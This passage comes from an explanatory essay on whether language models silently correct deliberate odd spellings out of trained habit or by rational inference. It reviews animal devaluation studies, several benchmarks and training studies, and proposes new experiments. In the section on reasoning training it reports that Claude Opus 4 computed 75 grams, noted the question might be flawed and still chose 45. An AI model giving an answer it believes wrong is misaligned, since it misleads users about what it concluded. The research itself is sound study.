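| Weak goal-directed control | Ignores the loss of value about equally after both | Impaired | Still ignores it |
| Excess habit | Ignores it only after extended training | Intact | Respects it again |

Unlike a rat, a language model learns from text that describes habits, so it might act habitually because that is how such stories usually go. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber use a "told copy", the same agent without the training, which reads a description of the training history and then takes the same test. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading a description.

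If the copy that was only given a description of the training history behaves differently from the trained copy, training had an effect that the description didn't. This inference holds only if the untrained copy can use such a description on some other task, since a small model might not be able to. Even then the evidence is limited, because reading a history and training on it can affect a model in different ways.

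Language models from other developers also predict the behavioural results in advance. If they correctly predict the excess-habit pattern, it doesn't count as evidence for habit, because text about habits could have produced it. The silencing step avoids this problem because the agent reads the same input before and after silencing, so any change in its response must come from the change inside the network.

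Silencing is also the hardest step to carry out. It requires a network whose habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart, and Schulz and Scheuber concede that current architectures rarely have them. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, did build an agent with separate parts. One controller retrieves habits from a memory drawn from a list of 571, another plans towards the current goal, and an arbiter scores each possible action:

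score = goal weight × value for the goal + habit weight × habit strength

Suppose both weights are 0.5. A habitual action with goal value 0.2 and habit strength 0.8 scores 0.50, which beats the 0.45 scored by a planned action with goal value 0.9 and no habit strength. If the experimenter switches the habit controller off and leaves the weights alone, the scores become 0.10 and 0.45, and the planned action wins. But the developers wrote these habits in, so switching them off would only confirm the design. The formula also shows that a habit can still respond somewhat to consequences. If the habitual action's goal value fell to 0, its score would drop to 0.40 and the planned action would win even with the habit controller on.

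Schulz and Scheuber state that nobody has run the proposed protocol, and no published study appears to have run an equivalent test on a language model since. They audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies on text-trained models used a told copy or an independent forecast.

Parts of the method already exist. In an earlier preprint, Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. The study shows that researchers can vary a model's history of consequences while holding its actions fixed, but it didn't test for habit because no outcome was devalued.

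A shorter version is enough to find out why a model corrected "prios", because that question doesn't depend on whether the process resembles anything in people. The experimenter would reward copies of an open model for fixing misspellings, training some briefly and others at length, and then tell them all that every fix now loses points. If a copy trained at length can state the new rule but still fixes the misspellings, that would be good evidence of habit, especially if the briefly trained copy stops.

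### Whether a prompt can have an outcome

One objection is that a language model has no outcome to devalue. A hungry rat wants the pellet, and the injection removes that desire. A language model answering a prompt receives nothing, and its weights don't change, so "You will lose 20 points" is just more text to read. On this view, a model that ignores the points might be indifferent to them, like a person who doesn't care about winning a game.

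Part of the objection applies to the animal experiments too. The rats also got no pellets in the final test, and acted on what they had already learned. People in the coin experiment also responded to a written announcement that some coins had lost their value. However, the two highest scorers won cinema vouchers, while a language model responding to a prompt has no real prize to win.

For a model that only answers prompts, "outcome" therefore has to mean a goal or consequence stated in the prompt. This fits the definition of habit as behaviour that a current goal doesn't drive, and it doesn't require the model to want anything. With this meaning, the test can show only that a stated goal fails to control a response, not that the model has stopped valuing something or ever valued it.

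The bet is the best check on indifference. If the model turns down a bad bet that puts its points at risk, then loses the same points by writing "priors", it isn't indifferent to points in general. Something about the familiar word keeps the stated penalty from affecting the answer.

The model may also be pursuing some other outcome, which is harder to rule out. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that people in the snack experiments sometimes kept pressing for food that they meant to eat later. A model might likewise keep correcting because training made tidy text a goal in itself, regardless of the points described in the prompt. The experimenter could test for this by offering another way to tidy the text, such as running a spellchecker over the copy afterwards at no risk to deliberate words. A model correcting for the sake of tidy text would then have no reason to make the risky correction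 itself, while a habit would still produce "priors".

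## Tracing the behaviour to what training rewarded

The last explanation is trained convention. Suppose that 95% of the odd spellings a model met during instruction tuning were mistakes, and that raters preferred answers that corrected the mistakes but kept the intentional spellings. A model that always corrected odd spellings would please the raters 95% of the time, while one that always copied them would do so only 5% of the time. Training would push the model towards correcting every odd spelling, including the rare one that was intentional.

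Such a policy is sensible on average. The model may follow it because it has stored an estimate that odd spellings are usually slips, which other evidence can still change. Or training may have linked near-misses directly to fixing them, which would be a habit. Both produce the same output until the situation visibly differs from training, such as when the prompt gives good reason to think the spelling is deliberate. Learning from reward doesn't always produce a habit, since Adams and Dickinson's rats learned to press the lever for a reward and their pressing was goal-directed.

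Training can produce a policy that depends on signs of reliability. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes an experiment in which each question came with a definition of a variable, and the definition's style indicated whether it agreed with the right answer. The model learned to use definitions in the reliable style and ignore the others, even for variables it had never seen. Requests with typos, however, may not contain a similar sign of reliability for a model to learn from.

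### Pretraining

Nobody rates answers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only predicts text, so an error that grows during this stage can't come from people rewarding corrections. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for such errors in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran the Inverse Scaling Prize's multiple-choice tasks on copies of each model saved at eight points in training, between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens.

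Accuracy on Memo Trap fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models. Before any instruction tuning, the models increasingly ended the proverb with the familiar "fonder" instead of the requested "heavy", so rewarded corrections can't be the whole explanation for that task.

On Resisting Correction, by contrast, accuracy generally rose with model size and training. Only the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse, after being among the best earlier in training. Michaelov and Bergen note a similar result in Anthropic's models, where only the largest, with 52 billion parameters, declined during training. Finding this decline in models from two developers makes it less likely to be a peculiarity of one model. Redefine showed no overall trend, although the two largest Pythia models seemed to decline.

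The Memo Trap result fits the view that habits grow through repetition. It also fits rational discounting, because a model that has read more text has better evidence that "fonder" usually comes next. Unlike the extended-training experiments on people, Michaelov and Bergen's study didn't change any outcome, so an error that grows with training doesn't show that the instruction had stopped affecting which word the model chose.

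Pretraining might also teach a model that copies tend to be cleaner than originals, because editors often fix typos when they quote someone. To check this, researchers could search the training text for repeated sentences and count how often the later version was cleaner.

### Instruction tuning

McKenzie and colleagues found a steeper decline on Resisting Correction in two tuned series: Anthropic's models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's FeedME models, trained on model-written answers that people had rated highly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning. The tuned Anthropic models were designed for dialogue, but the contest gave them plain text. Outsiders couldn't tell whether tuning was the only difference between OpenAI's GPT-3 series and its instruction-tuned successors. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) omits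 that comparison for this reason.

That paper compares Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. The prompt showed 16 examples for each label in a task such as marking film reviews as positive or negative, with all the labels swapped. The model then labelled a new review. Scoring used the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%. PaLM's score fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored clearly below the 50% expected from guessing.

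Flan-PaLM still used the examples. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", it did better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest model size. Tuning had made the models better at using examples in general, but it had also made familiar labels harder to override.

The tuned models may have been acting reasonably. The prompt contained 32 examples with swapped labels. If someone mislabels reviews independently 5% of the time, the chance of getting all 32 wrong is about 2 in 10⁴², so separate slips can't plausibly explain the swap. But a single mistake, such as swapping two column headings, would reverse every label, and a user who had made it would want the true labels.

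In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and arbitrary symbols as labels, so that the model could work out the task only from the examples in the prompt. They then tested it on swapped labels, which this training had not included. The training increased how often the models followed the swap, by 26.5 percentage points at the smallest size and 34 at the largest. This is good causal evidence that training data affect how strongly a model relies on a label's familiar meaning. On average, the models still did no better than guessing, so the training had weakened the old response but had not reliably taught them to follow the swap.

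A model can also come to rely less on the prompt without anyone rewarding corrections. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured, throughout instruction tuning, how much Llama, Mistral and Pythia models relied on the prompt when it contradicted their stored knowledge. Reliance rose at first and then fell, while scores on standard tests kept improving.

Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the prompt repeats something the model already knows. For instance, the prompt might include a passage stating that Paris is the capital of France, then ask for France's capital. The model can answer from the passage or from memory. Early in tuning, the largest errors come from examples that require the passage, and reducing them draws the model's attention to the prompt. Once those errors are small, the model reduces the remaining errors by answering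 from memory where it can, and its attention moves away from the prompt.

Two simpler explanations for the drop in reliance on context don't fit the results. Reliance still fell when the tuning data and the test had no facts in common, so the models weren't just memorising the test answers. It also fell when every training example came with context, so a shortage of such examples wasn't the cause. Adding examples that contradicted the model's knowledge helped, but only on tasks similar to the added ones. If the models had learned a general estimate of how far to trust a prompt, the benefit should have carried over more widely, although a careful learner might also have concluded that odd facts are deliberate only in that kind of task.

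In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information in the prompt when the prompt was in the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking. The 2024 version of the paper reports that few examples in three tuning datasets depended on information supplied by the user, which may have taught models to give the user's text less weight. When the researchers added a special token to the examples that did, the models learned to focus more on the user's text whenever the token appeared. A response triggered by the chat format looks like a habit, but a rational model could also use the format as evidence of what kind of request is likely.

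### Eight conventions turned upside down

Instruction tuning often uses answers written by paid annotators. According to *Inverse IFEval*, annotators tend to write idealised answers, with correct facts, tidy formatting and well-commented code. The paper says that models trained on these answers develop "cognitive inertia". Its benchmark reverses the annotators' conventions in eight ways. It has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the answers, and their grading was 98% accurate when checked against human experts. The table gives the lowest and highest English scores among 22 models, in per cent.

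| Kind of instruction | Items in both languages | What the model has to do | English scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Point out that a question is flawed, for example because no option is right | 6 to 66 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Write text containing specified errors, such as three typos | 14 to 88 |
| Code without comments | 198 | Leave out the usual explanatory notes | 62 to 86 |
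| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 16 to 73 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 0 to 94 |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Answer a simple question that resembles a classic problem | 38 to 71 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Follow only the last of several changed instructions | 40 to 85 |
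| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that contains false facts | 46 to 85 |

Scores on textual flaws vary widely, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model corrected something. The printed examples require the model to count errors as well as create them. Claude Opus 4 was asked to write three sentences with one, two and three typos, and it put four in the third, which doesn't suggest a habit of correcting errors. The open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to misspell six adjectives in a passage and misspelled only some of them.

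Other failures look more like habit. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Thinking was told to answer exactly one of five easy questions correctly and got all five right. Claude Opus 4 read a prompt that gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms and, several facts later, asked for the weight. It set up equations of motion and answered 91 kilograms. It may have started calculating because the prompt looked like a familiar physics problem, although a reader also has some reason to suspect a mistake when a question asks for a number it has already given.

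Repeated attempts suggest that the models could usually do what the instructions required. When the researchers kept the best of 32 answers to each item, four of the five models scored close to 90 or higher. Some of that gain is luck, because 32 tries give a model many chances to hit the right number of typos.

Idealised annotation is a plausible cause of these failures, but *Inverse IFEval* doesn't test it. The benchmark compares finished models whose training data differ in many unknown ways. Testing the cause would mean training the same model on two datasets, one with deliberate flaws and one without. The benchmark also assumes that all models share the same conventions. *ReFormBench* (2026), which tests formatting, avoids this assumption by first recording how each model answers a question without constraints, then asking for a format that differs from that model's default.

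### Reasoning training

*Inverse IFEval* reports that models with step-by-step reasoning did better overall. That seems to conflict with ReasoningTrap, where reasoning models mostly did worse on problems with changed conditions. The results for Inverse IFEval's own categories conflict in a similar way. The table gives scores, in per cent, for related models without and with long reasoning.

| Without long reasoning → with it | Textual flaws, English | Textual flaws, Chinese | Question correction, English | Question correction, Chinese |
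|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 36 → 57 | 26 → 71 | 35 → 6 | 45 → 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14 → 47 | 9 → 61 | 27 → 11 | 34 → 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 33 → 40 | 24 → 49 | 38 → 19 | 26 → 20 |

In all six comparisons, the reasoning models did better on textual flaws and worse on question correction. This is probably because the textual-flaws prompts explicitly ask for errors, so a model can restate that requirement and check its draft against it. The question-correction prompts don't indicate that the question is flawed, so the model has to object without being told to.

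Reasoning training may discourage models from objecting to a question. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with a known answer, and a model that rejects such a problem gets no reward. In one flawed question, a full cup weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The empty cup must therefore weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 worked out 75, noted that the question might be wrong and chose 45 anyway. The same pressure could explain the ReasoningTrap results, because nothing in those problems marks the change as deliberate and the famous version has a known answer.

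The pattern isn't universal. On the English question-correction items, o3 scored 57%, GPT-5 60% and gpt-oss-120b 66%, all above the 52% of GPT-4.1, which doesn't use long reasoning. The comparisons in the table also mix the effects of reasoning training with those of reasoning while answering. One Doubao model was tested with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, and scored higher overall with it on, so at least part of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself. No published study appears to have changed only what reasoning training rewards and then measured how often the model corrects odd text.

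### What developers ask for

Developers' published guidance asks models to infer what users mean. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one example, a user wants help with a particular bug, and Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, a model that has to copy "prios" should copy it as written and add a note if that would do no harm.

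The guidance therefore supports inferring likely mistakes, but gives little support for silently correcting them when asked for an exact copy. It is weak evidence of what training rewarded, because raters may prefer a clean answer to one that follows the written policy.

### Small models and ideal predictors

Whether training can produce rational inference is easier to test in small models, because researchers can control all the data the models receive. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on three artificial problems (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). In the simplest, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model predicts the next colour.

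The study compared the models with two ideal predictors that both apply Bayes' theorem but start from different priors. The memorizing predictor assumes that each sequence comes from one of the urns used in training. The generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could hold any mixture of colours.

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and a new sequence has 6 red balls and 4 blue ones. The mostly red urn is (0.9 ÷ 0.1)² = 81 times as likely as the other to have produced it, so the memorizing predictor gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 58%. After 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, the generalizing predictor gives 60%, but the memorizing predictor gives 90%, because the extra evidence has increased the probability it assigns to the wrong urn.

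The memorizing predictor weighs evidence correctly among the urns it allows for, but it gives a new urn zero probability whatever the evidence. A model whose training included no deliberate misspellings could likewise give zero prior probability to a misspelling being deliberate. An assurance that it was deliberate would then have no effect, and the model's behaviour would look like a habit from the outside even though it followed Bayes' theorem.

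Models trained on few urns came to match the memorizing predictor, and models trained on many matched the generalizing one. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and switched to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with a formula that, in outline, is:

log-odds of memorizing = advantage in predicting the training data − penalty for complexity

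The first term grows with the amount of training, though less than proportionally. The second grows with the number of urns, because a longer list is more complicated to store. After only three numbers were adjusted, the formula predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly. On linear regression, another of the problems, it accounted for 97% of the variation. Wider networks memorized more, which loosely resembles larger models doing worse on Memo Trap.

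The study shows that a network can learn a nearly ideal strategy for its training data, and that the variety of the data helps determine which strategy it learns. But Wurgaft and colleagues applied the formula only to sequences from tasks used in training, and the question about odd text depends mostly on what happens in new situations.

### The missing experiment

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They tuned two copies of each of three open models, one on examples with supporting documents and one on examples without. They then asked the models questions and supplied documents that contradicted the models' knowledge. The copies tuned with documents gave the document's answer 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 54% to 61% for the others. They also varied the share of training examples with documents from 0% to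 100%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. A larger share generally made a model better at using documents and slightly worse at answering without them.

Training can therefore set how heavily a model relies on its prompt. But Lee and colleagues assumed that the documents were reliable, so their models had no chance to learn when to doubt one. An experiment is still needed that varies what odd text in the prompt usually means during training.

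An experimenter would train three copies of one model on the same number of requests to reproduce a text containing one odd spelling. The spelling would be deliberate in 5% of the first copy's requests, 50% of the second's and 95% of the third's. Training would reward correcting the spelling when it was a mistake and keeping it when it was deliberate.

The experiment has to separate practice from this share, because a copy trained mostly on slips also gets more practice writing corrected words. The experimenter would therefore use test words, such as "priors", that are never misspelled in training and appear equally often for all three copies. The copies would then have the same practice with "priors" but different experience of what an odd spelling means. A second comparison would fix the share at 50% and show some test words 10 times and others 1,000 times. If corrections depend on how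 often a word was shown and not on the share, repetition is the better explanation.

A stored estimate and a trained habit would produce the same behaviour on plain prompts, because the first copy has also had more practice at repairing in general. We need the assurance and stakes tests to tell them apart. The table shows what a rational model would conclude from each share if an assurance divided the odds of a slip by 100. The last column gives the loss from a wrong correction above which copying is the better choice, when a right correction is worth 1.

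| Deliberate share in training | Chance of a slip, plain prompt | Chance of a slip after the assurance | Cost above which copying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 16% | 19 |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

The first copy is the most informative. If it has stored an estimate, it should correct "prios" on a plain prompt and stop when it reads the assurance. It should also stop when the penalty for a wrong correction is 50, but not when it is 10. If it keeps correcting in all of these cases, training has produced a habit, provided it can still understand assurances and penalties.

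That last condition needs a check. The training prompts should not mention intentions or penalties, because a copy could learn the exceptions by rote if they did. But training on thousands of prompts without such statements might teach the copies to ignore them. The experimenter can test for this with an unrelated question, such as whether a baker who says the salt was left out on purpose forgot to add it.

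The urn results suggest another variation, in which one group of copies would train on deliberate spellings of a single kind, such as product names, and another would train on many kinds, including dialect, jokes and old documents. Both would then be tested on a kind absent from their training, such as a code word. If only the second group reproduces the spelling when the prompt says it is deliberate, the first group's errors come from too narrow a range of training examples, and more varied data would be the obvious remedy.
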